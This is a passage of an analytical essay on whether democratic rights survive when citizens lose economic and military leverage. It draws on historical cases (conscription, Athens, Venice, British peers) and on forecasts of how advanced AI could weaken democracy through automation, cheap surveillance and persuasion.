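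Middle-income Americans nevertheless got much of what they wanted, because they usually agreed with the affluent. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same proposals and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the original model could miss ordinary citizens' influence, partly because the two groups' opinions are so hard to separate.

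Counting majorities is also flawed, because it treats a narrow difference of opinion like a wide one. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens looked at policies on which support among affluent and middle-income Americans differed by at least ten points, and found that the government responded to the affluent and hardly at all to the middle. The evidence probably shows that affluent Americans have more influence, but not that middle-income Americans have none.

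Later studies found a similar tilt toward the rich in Germany (Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, 2021) and the Netherlands (Wouter Schakel, 2021). Ruben Mathisen and colleagues then compared those two countries with Norway and Sweden, and found that policy followed the preferences of the rich more closely in all four. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, covered many more countries and found a small advantage for the rich.

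Sweden and Norway have strong unions but have not largely escaped this inequality, which suggests that weak unions are not its main cause. Unions may still reduce it. Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller (2021) found that members of the US Congress responded more equally to rich and poor constituents in districts with more union members. But there is little sign that American policy closely followed ordinary people's wishes when unions were strong and stopped doing so when they declined. Gilens's data for the 1960s are more limited, and they don't show that rich and poor had equal influence then.

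The agreement between rich and middle-income voters may matter more for the future than exactly how far politicians favour the rich. It gives the middle much of what it wants even if politicians listen mainly to the rich. The two groups presumably agree partly because both earn most of their income by working and want a growing economy with plenty of jobs. If most income came from machines that a few people owned, the two groups would agree much less about taxes and public spending, and the middle would have to rely on its own influence.

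### Weaker workers, but not unnecessary ones

Even in the United States, where the labour share fell furthest, workers still receive more than half of business output. Their share fell from 65% to 52.8%, a loss of just under a fifth, whereas in the earlier example of an automated democracy, income from work fell from 60% of the total to about 7%.

American employers haven't cut back on human work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that hours worked in non-farm businesses grew by 0.4% a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, while the labour share fell to a record low. Governments still depend on workers for revenue. Income taxes and social security contributions, which come largely from wages, supply about half of tax revenue in the average OECD country.

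Rich democracies therefore provide decent evidence that elections can survive a large fall in workers' organisation and a moderate fall in their share of income. This counts against the version of determinism in which regimes adjust quickly to any change in bargaining power. But in the simplified version of Weingast's game, the chance that united resistance succeeds could fall from 100% to just over 60% before a ruler cancelled an election. In rich countries, workers' chance of success may have fallen part of the way to that threshold since 1980, and their democracies would look the same however close the threshold was.

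## Historical cases where power lost its material base

The decline of unions is too recent for anyone to know its eventual effect on democracy. Older cases have longer records, and in some the outcome is known. Conscripts in modern democracies, the rowers of ancient Athens, the merchants of medieval Venice and the landowners of Victorian Britain all lost some of the leverage behind their political rights. For each case, the useful facts are who held the rights, what leverage supported those rights, when that leverage fell, what happened to the rights and how long it took.

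### The end of mass armies

Ordinary men in the great powers became more valuable to their governments in the late nineteenth century, when armies began to need millions of them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) attributes these larger armies mainly to railways. Earlier armies fed themselves largely from the land they marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. Trains could bring food and ammunition from far away. France had about 732,000 soldiers in 1794, or 2.7% of its population, and over five million in the First World War, or more than 15%.

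Onorato and colleagues collected army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared each country's wartime armies over time. Armies were about 2 million men larger after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a campaign, then about 1.2 million smaller after 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points and then fell by 2.0. The proposed reason for the fall is that a government that can hit distant targets precisely needs fewer infantry.

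The evidence is much stronger for railways than for missiles. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are left out. Countries with cruise missiles were also not clearly less likely to use conscription.

Many governments stopped calling up young men. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. France, Spain and Italy followed between 2001 and 2005, and Germany in 2011. All six still hold competitive elections. Some theories that build on Andreski's work imply that governments granted the vote in exchange for military service, but none of these six took it away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers.

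Hungary ended conscription in 2004 and later became an electoral autocracy. But Turkey kept conscription and became one too, so conscription does not guarantee democracy.

Britain and the United States had also relied on conscripts only briefly. By Onorato and colleagues' dates, Britain conscripted in 1916–18 and 1939–60, and the United States in 1917–18 and 1940–73. Both kept holding elections between the wars, when neither had conscription, and Britain gave women the vote on equal terms with men in 1928. Democracy in these two countries didn't need a standing mass army, though politicians may have remembered that they could need one again.

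Conscription has returned in parts of Europe. Lithuania restored it in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2023, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Why Europe isn’t ready for a return to compulsory military service*. Croatia followed in 2026, and *Defence* (Trindade Pereira, 2026) counts at least ten EU members with some form of it. Germany now requires 18-year-old men to register, and *Reservistendienst in der Bundeswehr soll neu geregelt werden* (Hausding, 2026) describes a government bill that would allow the compulsory call-up of reservists. The war in Ukraine is an important reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that Ukraine has struggled to recruit enough troops to match Russia's rate of mobilisation, so precision weapons haven't made troop numbers irrelevant.

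These conscript forces are too small to be mass armies. About 800 Croatians reported for the first two-month course in March 2026, and only 5–10% of young Swedes serve each year, according to DW's *As Germany mulls military service return, what about Europe?*. But the return of conscription means that military leverage shrank without disappearing. The men whom governments stopped calling up also kept working and paying taxes. Their experience is good evidence that democracy can survive losing one of its material supports, but much weaker evidence that it can survive losing all of them together.

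### Athens

Athens was a democracy for nearly all of the period from 508 to 322 BC, though one that excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners. Carugati and Ober (2024), in *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413–403)*, estimate that up to 50,000 of its about 350,000 people were citizens in the mid-fifth century. Poor citizens could speak and vote in the assembly, sit on juries and serve on the council that set the assembly's agenda.

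Poor Athenians also rowed the triremes, the standard warships, which each needed about 170 rowers. The fleet controlled an empire whose payments helped fund the democracy. An anonymous critic of the system admitted in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, wrongly attributed to Xenophon, that the poor were right to have more than the rich because "it is the people who man the ships".

Athenian democracy's first two collapses came soon after naval disasters. Athens lost a huge expedition to Sicily in 413 BC, and oligarchs seized power in 411. Many of the remaining sailors, who were at the island of Samos, refused to accept the new regime, which fell within months. In 405 Sparta captured nearly the whole fleet. Athens surrendered the following spring, gave up its empire and was allowed only 12 warships. Thirty oligarchs then took over the city, backed by a Spartan garrison.

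Democracy returned in 403, when the navy was close to its weakest. This counts against the impression, from the events so far, that material power determines the regime with hardly any lag. Exiled democrats captured the port of Piraeus and fought the oligarchs, and the Spartan king Pausanias then allowed the restoration, as Livius' *Citizenship for the liberators of Athens* recounts. The democrats had force of their own, some of it from foreign residents who had no vote to defend, but they didn't have a fleet that the city depended on.

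Carugati and Ober trace the collapse of Athenian democracy to a crisis of legitimacy as well as to military defeat and an organised opposition. The assembly's decisions could not be appealed, and some had gone badly wrong. After 403, the Athenians revised their institutions and began paying citizens to attend the assembly, although they no longer had an empire to fund the payments. If the fleet and its revenue had sustained democracy, we would hardly expect poor citizens to get a new payment just after losing both.

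The navy did recover. Gabrielsen, in *The Piraeus and the Athenian Navy*, gives totals from inscriptions that recorded the contents of the dockyards.

| Year (BC) | Warships |
|---|---|
| 378/7 | At least 103 |
| 357/6 | 283 |
| 353/2 | 349 |
| 330/29 | 410 |
| 325/4 | 417 |
| 323/2 | About 365 |

By the 320s the fleet was approaching its size under the empire. Historians disagree about how well it performed. David Pritchard argues that it did poorly until about 340, because rich men who were supposed to captain and help pay for ships kept going to court to avoid the duty. Gabrielsen (2026), in *Fleet Dispatches in Fourth-Century BC Athens*, replies that the procedures were strict and usually quick. One decree set a fine of 10,000 drachmas for disobeying its orders and offered gold wreaths to the first three captains who had their ships ready.

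But the number of ships overstates how much Athens needed its poor citizens. Rowing all 360 triremes it owned in 325/4 would have taken about 61,000 men, twice the number of citizens. Only 32 triremes were at sea, and they would have needed about 5,400 rowers. *Athenian naval power in the fourth century* suggests that commanders in an earlier decade usually had about thirty ships. Some rowers were foreigners or slaves, as in the fifth century. The poor had probably regained much of their naval leverage by the 320s, but less than the table suggests.

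That leverage didn't save them from Macedon. King Philip defeated Athens and its allies on land in 338 but left the democracy in place. After his son Alexander died in 323, Athens joined a revolt and lost at sea as well as on land. The settlement of 322 limited citizenship by wealth, and a Macedonian garrison enforced it. According to *The Death of Athenian Democracy?* (Lane, 2026), the settlement took the vote from well over half of those who had held it.

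Athenians restored democracy briefly in 318 and again in 307, 288 and 229, sometimes with the help of one Macedonian warlord against another. The assembly, council and courts kept working for centuries, but they often had little to decide or few citizens taking part. Lane therefore separates a city's independence from the share of its people who take part in governing it.

Athenian democracy ended in 322, eighty-two years after Athens lost its empire. Athens had largely recovered its naval power in the meantime, and a stronger state imposed the change, so the gap was not a lag between cause and effect. Athens fits the version of determinism in which rivals destroy democracies much better than the version in which a domestic elite stops needing the poor.

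### Venice

Venice at first had a powerful doge, or head of state, whose office was hereditary in practice. *International trade and institutional change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) argues that long-distance trade first opened Venetian politics and later closed them. Trade enriched a broad group of merchants, who used their new wealth to end hereditary succession in 1032 and establish a parliament, later called the Great Council, in 1172.

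A contract called the *colleganza* helped men without much money enter foreign trade. An investor who stayed in Venice supplied the capital, a travelling merchant took the goods abroad and sold them, and the two shared the profit. A young man could build up his own wealth this way. The leverage behind political rights in this period was commercial wealth, which was spread across many families and open to newcomers.

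Trade kept growing, but a small group became far richer than the rest. In 1297 new rules gave preference to men who had recently sat in the Great Council. By 1323 membership was hereditary. Puga and Trefler say the whole process took almost four decades from 1297, because the same group also put up barriers to the most profitable kinds of trade. They trace the change through the names of 8,103 council members and their families' use of the *colleganza*.

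The council grew at first, from a few hundred members to over a thousand, because the new rules admitted many established families at once. But they also made it harder for newly successful families to get in, so someone who measured political openness by counting seats would have wrongly thought that Venice was becoming more democratic.

In Puga and Trefler's materialist explanation, trade changed the distribution of income, and political power followed. Wealth became concentrated gradually, so nobody can say exactly when the lesser merchants lost their leverage. This makes it hard to tell how quickly political power adjusted, even though hereditary membership came soon after the first restrictions. Causation also ran both ways. Once the richest families controlled the council, they could use it to keep others out of the best trade, weakening them further. Acemoglu and Robinson's contest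 leaves out this feedback.

The closed council lasted until 1797, long after Venice had lost its leading place in trade between Europe and Asia. In the seventeenth century it sold membership to new families to pay for a war against the Ottomans, which kept the institution going without opening it very far. It finally voted to dissolve itself as Napoleon's army threatened the city. The rise of the oligarchy supports determinism, but its later history supports institutional persistence, because it protected the families already inside, who kept their political rights after losing much of the commercial power that had created them.

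### The British landed elite

In 1870 the British House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, could veto any law. Landed families also supplied many members of the elected House of Commons and of most cabinets. Land gave them rents, local influence and control over tenants, who had to vote in public until 1872. A government survey in the 1870s found that about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land.

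Railways and steamships then brought cheap grain from North America. A quarter (about 220 kilograms) of British wheat sold for around 57 shillings in 1877 and 23 in 1894. Farm rents fell by roughly 25 percent, and by more in the wheat-growing east. Land prices fell too. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the start of the aristocracy's decline to around 1880.

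The Lords still had their veto in 1893, when they voted 419 to 41 against a bill the Commons had passed to give Ireland its own parliament. Ireland got no such law for another two decades. Formal power can evidently have large effects well after the wealth behind it has begun to shrink.

In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land and high incomes, although by long-standing custom the Lords had left such matters to the Commons. The Liberal government kept power through two elections in 1910, and the king agreed to appoint hundreds of new peers if the Lords refused to give way. In August 1911 they accepted the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. It ended their power to block tax and spending bills and let them delay most others for only two years. A law of 1949 cut the delay to one year, and another in 1999 removed all but 92 of the hereditary members.

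The House of Lords lost its veto about 35 years after farm incomes fell, and most hereditary peers lost their seats after about 120. Falling land values were only part of the cause. The reforms of 1867 and 1884 had also strengthened the Lords' opponents by giving the vote to millions of working men. Some peers still had plenty of money from coal or city property, and governments had been giving peerages to industrialists. The landed elite had become weaker relative to its rivals but still held considerable power.

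The timing suggests that a weakened group can keep formal rights for a long time if it avoids using them against something a stronger group badly wants. The peers lost the veto after using it to protect themselves from tax. Voters in Acemoglu and Robinson's contest face a similar limit on how heavily they can tax the elite.

Prussia's landowners faced the same cheap grain but used their political power to protect their incomes. Germany introduced grain tariffs in 1879, and a Prussian voting system that favoured the rich lasted until the revolution of 1918. A group whose economic position starts to weaken may be able to use the formal rights it still has to rebuild that position. British landowners had less chance to do this, because cheap bread was popular with a much more urban electorate.

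### How long the rights lasted

| Group | Leverage | When it fell | What happened to its rights | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American men | Service in mass armies | 1960 and 1973, when conscription ended | They kept the vote | 66 and 53 years so far |
| Poor Athenians | Rowing the fleet | 405 BC, with a later recovery | Lost in 404, regained in 403, lost to Macedon in 322 | About a year, then 82 years |
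| Lesser Venetian merchants | Wealth from trade | Gradually, before and after 1297 | Richer merchants closed the council | 26 years from the first restrictions |
| British hereditary peers | Income from land | From the late 1870s | Parliament removed the veto, then most of their seats | About 35 years, then 120 |

These times vary too much for an average to be meaningful. How the rights ended seems more informative. In Venice, an elite that already sat in the council used its rules to exclude others. In Britain, the peers gave way under threat to an elected majority, but kept their property and a reduced role. Athens lost its democracy to a foreign army, which could have happened whether or not the city still needed its rowers.

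Venice is the least reassuring of these cases and probably the closest to what people fear from AI. New economic opportunities there first spread wealth and then concentrated it, and the winners rewrote the rules. But the losers were a minority of fairly prosperous merchants in a city where most people had never had a say. None of these cases involves a modern electorate of millions, with parties, courts and a long habit of voting, losing most of its economic value at once.

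The lags also depend on the starting date. For the British peers, the lag is 65 years if counted from 1846, when Parliament repealed the tariffs that protected their grain, but 17 if counted from 1894, when wheat prices reached their low. Greif and Laitin's quasi-parameters raise the same difficulty, because conditions that change slowly have no obvious date from which to count. A determinist who chooses the date afterwards can make almost any lag look reasonable, and an opponent can use the same freedom to make it look too long to matter.

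### The sample that would answer the question

These four cases are a small sample, well recorded and chosen by people who knew how they ended. Historians also write more about dramatic losses of rights than about rights that continued. Suppose 100 groups lost their leverage, and 20 of them then lost their rights. If historians wrote about half of those 20 losses but only one in twenty of the 80 survivals, a reader would find ten losses and four survivals, and the rate of loss would appear to be 71% instead of 20%.

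A case that points the other way is easy to find. In the Swiss cantons of Glarus and Appenzell Innerrhoden, citizens still meet outdoors to vote on laws, as their ancestors did in the Middle Ages, when Swiss pikemen were among the most feared soldiers in Europe. Firearms ended the pikemen's advantage in the sixteenth century, but the assemblies survived, except for an interruption after the French invasion of 1798. This example was also chosen with hindsight, and Switzerland still conscripts its men, so it proves little by itself.

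A better study would start with a list of groups that held political rights and select those whose leverage fell by a stated amount, without first looking at what happened to their rights. Leverage might be measured by the share of soldiers or tax revenue a group supplied. The study would compare these groups with similar ones whose leverage didn't fall. Ideally the fall would have an outside cause, as it did when American grain reduced the leverage of landowners across Europe. Researchers would also need to record capture, negotiated loss and conquest separately, and check whether surviving institutions still decided anything important.

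The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose that losing leverage raises a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown from 0.23% to 1%. Over 1,000 democracy-years after the loss, such as 20 countries for 50 years each, we would expect two or three breakdowns if leverage made no difference and ten if it did. A researcher who treated six or more breakdowns as evidence of an effect would wrongly find one about 3% of the time and miss a real one about 7% of the time. But this assumes that the countries are independent and that the extra risk starts at once.

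Older European institutions could supply some of these numbers. Guilds won and lost seats on the councils of many medieval cities, and rulers stopped calling parliaments once they could raise taxes without them. *The Rise and Decline of European Parliaments* (2012), by Jan Luiten van Zanden, Eltjo Buringh and Maarten Bosker, records how often parliaments met between 1188 and 1789. Adding a measure of how much each ruler needed the people represented there would give a much fairer test than four famous cases. But it would mostly test whether merchants, nobles and townsmen kept their rights, because hardly any of those institutions gave the majority a vote.

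## Forecasts for democracy under advanced AI

No country has yet had a population with a secure vote but almost no leverage, so forecasters have to extrapolate. Most of the pessimistic ones argue that rulers will stop needing citizens and that democracy will then fade. They give different reasons for this and disagree about how soon it will happen.

### Is democracy a passing phase?

Ben Garfinkel's essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) starts from how rare democracy has been. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until about 200 years ago. Other social trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. Garfinkel gave about a four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, if people and states still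 exist.

A rule of thumb from the physicist J. Richard Gott gives a similar answer. If something has lasted *T* years, and we have no reason to think we are seeing it at a special point in its life, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). With *T* at 200, the rule gives democracy a 95% chance of lasting another ten years, 67% for a hundred and 17% for a thousand. But Garfinkel doesn't count how many two-century trends reversed and how many continued. Some, such as Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer. Historians also write less about short-lived trends, so even a careful count could mislead.

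The survival record of individual countries looks more encouraging, but at the 0.23% yearly risk of breakdown for rich democracies in Przeworski and Limongi's data, only about 10% of them would get through a thousand years without one. That matters less if countries that lose democracy usually regain it, but Garfinkel argues that with widespread automation they might not. He describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and widespread automation, where conditions happen to suit democracy, and thinks that after it democracy could hardly develop. If so, his forecast could come true even if automation never made existing democracies more fragile.

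Garfinkel expects advanced AI to make democracies more fragile because it would reverse much of what industrialisation did. Factory owners were harder to expropriate than landlords, and they benefited from publicly funded schools. In a world without work, most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments. Voters would have more reason to demand redistribution, and elites would get nothing back from spending on the public. Garfinkel is cautious about this part of the argument because theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm.

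### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without a coup or an AI trying to seize control. Firms replace workers because machines do the job better, and officials consult AI about which laws to pass and how to write them. Governments then rely less on people's work and support, so they have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step might seem sensible to whoever takes it. Historical institutionalists would call this process drift, since politicians would still formally make the decisions while people lost power.

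In an interview, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, compared voters to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings likewise began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a formal position can lose its real power, but not that this happens quickly. British peers kept their veto for about 35 years after farm incomes fell.

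Kulveit and colleagues worry that humanity as a whole could lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to their paper, doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let this happen if their AI systems did what they wanted. It accepts, however, that everyone else could lose power to this small group, which would itself be bad for democracy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while society deteriorates. A country in serious political trouble might stop building data centres, which would slow the whole process.

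In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful people will stop investing in ordinary people once AI supplies their income, much as some rulers do when they can live on oil revenue. They grant that governments and cultures have a lot of inertia and that incentives don't guarantee outcomes, but think material incentives shape societies in the long run. Their evidence includes the resource curse and Ian Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, which argues that farming made nearly all societies hierarchical and that industry later rewarded educated and relatively free populations. They also draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, which argues that states must adopt competitive forms of organisation.

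The evidence from oil supports the argument from material leverage less than its proponents suggest, because oil seems to keep autocracies in place without clearly harming established democracies. Morris's examples support a long-run connection between economies and political values, but don't show whether democracy would last ten years or two hundred after automation. Competition between states is the most worrying part of the argument, because it could end a democracy even if its citizens and leaders wanted to keep it.

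Drago and Laine also consider whether AI might end that competition. Abundance would soften its effects, but states have kept competing as they grew richer. A single world power could end it, but nobody could remove that power if it became corrupt. New tools for cooperation could help, but Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before such tools are ready.

Von Knebel adds that AI could help autocracies overcome a past weakness in processing information. Soviet planners couldn't process enough of it to run an economy well, but AI might let a central government do so. Of democracy's advantages, he thinks better use of information is the most likely to disappear. Autocrats may also have fewer scruples about using automated weapons. He expects that elites might still provide basic services to people they no longer needed, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that these autocracies could be the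 most stable of all.

His review largely leaves out earlier experience of political pluralism and the influence of democratic neighbours, because he considers them less central and harder to change. But these are among the main things that could sustain democracy without leverage, so we can't tell from his conclusion whether they would be enough. *When the Robots Rise*, by Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk (The National Interest, 2016), similarly predicted that democracy would fail once automation had removed the middle class, because deep inequality would turn elites against democracy.

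### Can elections repair the damage?

Boix (2021) gives a less deterministic forecast in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*. He thinks the most probable outcome is "quasi-automation", in which machines replace everyone except highly skilled workers, but he also considers full automation. In both cases he expects advanced economies to become richer and more unequal. He still thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely in these economies.

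One of his reasons is the historical record, in which Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person in 1996 dollars, and none was in a country above $10,000. His data end before Hungary became an electoral autocracy, and every country in them still needed workers. But like Przeworski and Limongi, he also argues that extra money matters less to people who are already rich, which could still be true after automation. He cites his research with Pablo Beramendi and Daniel Stegmueller, which found that high levels of development cancel the harm inequality does to democratic stability.

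Abundance can also make sharing cheaper more directly. Guaranteeing everyone $20,000 a year takes 40% of national income when that income is $50,000 a person, but only 10% if automation raises it to $200,000. The saving disappears if voters want a fixed share of the total instead of a fixed amount. Taxes on capital can also be costly. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports an IMF model of Britain in which a 15% tax on capital income cost households more than twice as much as it raised.

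Boix's other reason is that elections give politicians an incentive to fix problems voters care about. If AI hurts enough people, parties can win votes by offering retraining, redistribution or limits on automation. He calls this "re-equilibration" and thinks it can work if the shock is not too sudden or large and if politicians still answer to the public. He is less sure that politicians will still answer to the public. In the United States, the richest 0.01% of households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012.

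Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a process that runs the other way. Inequality gives the rich more influence, which weakens democracy, and a weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality. Both processes could operate at once, and an invented example shows why the size of the shock would then matter. Let *E* be the political damage done by inequality. Between one election and the next, the damage grows by 10% if nobody acts. Voters force politicians to undo 30% of it, but this falls by two percentage points for each unit of damage already done. Damage at the next election is then

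*E*(0.8 + 0.02*E*).

Elections gradually repair the damage if *E* is below 10, but the damage keeps growing if *E* is above 10. A single shock of 12 therefore causes damage that keeps growing. If it is split into two shocks of 6, five elections apart, *E* never exceeds 9.6 and elections can repair the damage.

Boix is more pessimistic about poorer countries. Many of them industrialised by offering cheap labour, and firms that use robots could move production back to richer markets. Governments in poorer countries would have to deal with unemployment and inequality with far less money. Democracies that own hardly any AI could therefore be among the first to fail because of it.

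One of Boix's hopeful assumptions, that AI would make capital more mobile and so democracy safer, already looks weaker. He reasoned in 2021 that digital know-how can move anywhere, but von Knebel compares AI's assets to oil reserves, which can't be moved. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's need for computing power has increased investment in fixed assets and concentrated capital. This gives technology companies a stronger interest in controlling their regulators. The paper concludes that AI may strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt new policies, a much milder forecast than Garfinkel's. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the destruction of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

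### The argument in four premises

The pessimistic forecasts rest on roughly the following premises.

1. Democracy survives because the powerful need or fear ordinary people.
2. Advanced AI will end that need and that fear.
3. Nothing else will give ordinary people comparable leverage.
4. Democratic institutions cannot last without such leverage.

Critics of the claim that democracy's survival depends on leverage can point out that power often rests on rules instead of physical strength. Shareholders keep factories they couldn't run or defend because courts and police recognise their title. In online debates about AI, some people have argued that voters are in much the same position, and they doubt that American democracy survives mainly because workers get about 60% of national income instead of nothing. The best reply is that most workers have a tolerable life and would risk it in a revolt,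 whereas an elite with obedient machines would risk very little by ending democracy. The shareholder example shows why weaker people respect the rights of stronger ones, but it doesn't show that the reverse will hold.

The prediction that AI will end people's leverage could be wrong if some work always needs humans. Dorrell describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines can eventually do everything people can. The economist Alex Imas expects future jobs in care, teaching and hospitality, where customers want a human. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that such jobs provide an income but hardly any leverage, because the economy would keep running if podcasters and personal chefs went on strike. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) also supports the prediction, reporting that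 labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of sufficiently advanced automation.

Rulers might still fear citizens they no longer need. Von Knebel notes that autonomous weapons could spread widely enough for citizens to threaten their rulers, although terrorists could then get them too.

Defenders of persistence respond to the claim that nothing will replace leverage by saying that voters would keep legal control of taxation and could own part of the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when wages disappear, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned at more than 50%. But tax laws and shares are de jure power, just like the vote, so they can't protect it from people who are able to ignore the law, though they could change how many people want to. Boix suggests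 giving everyone some capital at birth and letting them spend only the returns, which would make many more people want property rights enforced. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. That timing makes sense because voters may need their present leverage to get such a law passed.

Few writers defend at length the view that institutions could last without leverage. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* makes the case only in passing. The paper is mainly pessimistic, but it ranks institutional inertia as the most likely reason its argument would be wrong, because the people with jobs and guns may not want chaos. Participants in online debates go further, arguing that a billionaire who built a private robot army would alarm the government, which has the right and the motive to stop it. They also argue that governments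 could design military AI to obey the law more reliably than soldiers do.

The pessimists reply that the greater danger comes from an army the government has already automated. A president or a few generals could then seize power without persuading thousands of people to help them. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it. A plot that needs 1,000 people has almost no chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has about a 90% chance. The plotters would still have to coordinate, but there might be far fewer of them. How long institutions last could therefore depend on rules that nobody has written yet, such as how many people must approve an order before the machines carry it out.

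The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each one an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give all four together a 41% chance. Democracy could also fail for other reasons, so the remaining 59% isn't the chance that it survives.

### How AI could differ from every past case

Citizens' past losses of leverage, such as the end of conscription and the decline of unions, were partial. Advanced AI could reduce the state's dependence on citizens to almost nothing and, as in Weingast's game, there may be no warning of democratic breakdown as that dependence declines.

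AI could also affect the economy, the army and the administration at the same time. Suppose strikes, disobedient soldiers and disobedient officials each have an independent 50% chance of stopping a ruler who cancels an election. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 87.5%. If strikes stop working, the chance is still 75%, which is above the 60% needed to deter the ruler in the simplified version of Weingast's game. If soldiers become unnecessary too, it falls to 50% and the ruler cancels the election. The end of conscription or the decline of unions may therefore have been harmless only while the other checks remained.

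Administration has received less attention than work and war, but repression used to require a lot of labour. Page (2026) reports in *AI and democracy* that the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. In principle, a state could assign an AI agent to watch every citizen. This would make surveillance cheaper and replace many of the people who might leak information or refuse orders.

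The change could also be too fast for institutions to adapt. American unions took about 70 years to shrink from a third of employees to a tenth, so voters had 17 presidential elections in which to respond. In 2021 Garfinkel could still cite a survey in which the average AI researcher expected full automation to take up to about 150 years. If most of the change came within five years, Boix's re-equilibration would have to happen within one or two elections.

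Finally, AI could make political influence cheaper to buy. That would be one way to raise φ, the power that money buys in Acemoglu and Robinson's contest. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a governing elite that needs majority support for its policy and can pay to change people's minds. Changing a person's opinion costs more the further it has to move. The elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change from year to year.

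Suppose that getting its way for a year is worth 10 to the elite, and that shifting a share *x* of the public costs 1,000*x*². If the elite considers only that year, it will pay to win over up to 10% of the public, so it can pass a policy that starts with 40% support but not one that starts with 30%. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, the elite can pass the second policy too, and if AI cuts it to a twenty-fifth, the elite can get a majority for any policy.

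In Kunievsky's model, a single elite tends to push opinion towards an even split, because a narrow majority is cheaper to reverse if the elite later changes its mind. Suppose persuasion costs a quarter of its original level, 70% of people support what the elite wants this year, and there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year. If it gives next year 0.9 times as much weight as this one, its best choice is to reduce support for its own policy to about 64%. When two rival elites take turns in power, the one in office also has a reason to make its majority too expensive for the other to reverse. It may therefore push support beyond 70%, so cheaper persuasion can unite the public as well as divide it.

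Elections in this model are honest and the majority always gets what it supports, but the elite has determined the majority's views. An observer who checked only the voting would see a healthy democracy. However, Kunievsky assumes that persuasion works and that citizens have no AI of their own. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which using AI to look into political questions improved their knowledge roughly as much as searching the internet did. He also describes a Brazilian project that has used software since 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Such tools could make voters harder to manipulate, provided the companies that supply them don't favour particular interests.

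### Where things stand in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks mostly involve software. METR estimates that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It earlier estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026), so the rate depends somewhat on the tasks and the period.

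At the November rate, the horizon would double 13 times in a four-year presidential term, from 27 hours to more than a century of full-time work. So long an extrapolation is unreliable, but even a much slower rise would be fast compared with the time it takes to change a constitution or a tax system.

American employment has changed much less. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) reports an unemployment rate of 4.0%, although hiring has stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 0.13% of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The bank also estimates that construction related to data centres employs 319,000 more people than past trends would suggest, but it sees AI reducing jobs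 in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

AI capability has risen very fast, but aggregate employment doesn't yet show the fall in the value of human labour that the pessimistic argument requires. The US labour share is at a record low, but most of its decline came before AI could do much office work. Unreliability may explain part of the gap between capability and employment effects. An employer who wants to replace a worker usually needs more than a 50% success rate, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring performance at 99% would take many more tasks. Firms also need time to reorganise. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* shows that forecasts of which jobs are most vulnerable differ widely, so economists can't say with much confidence where losses would appear first.

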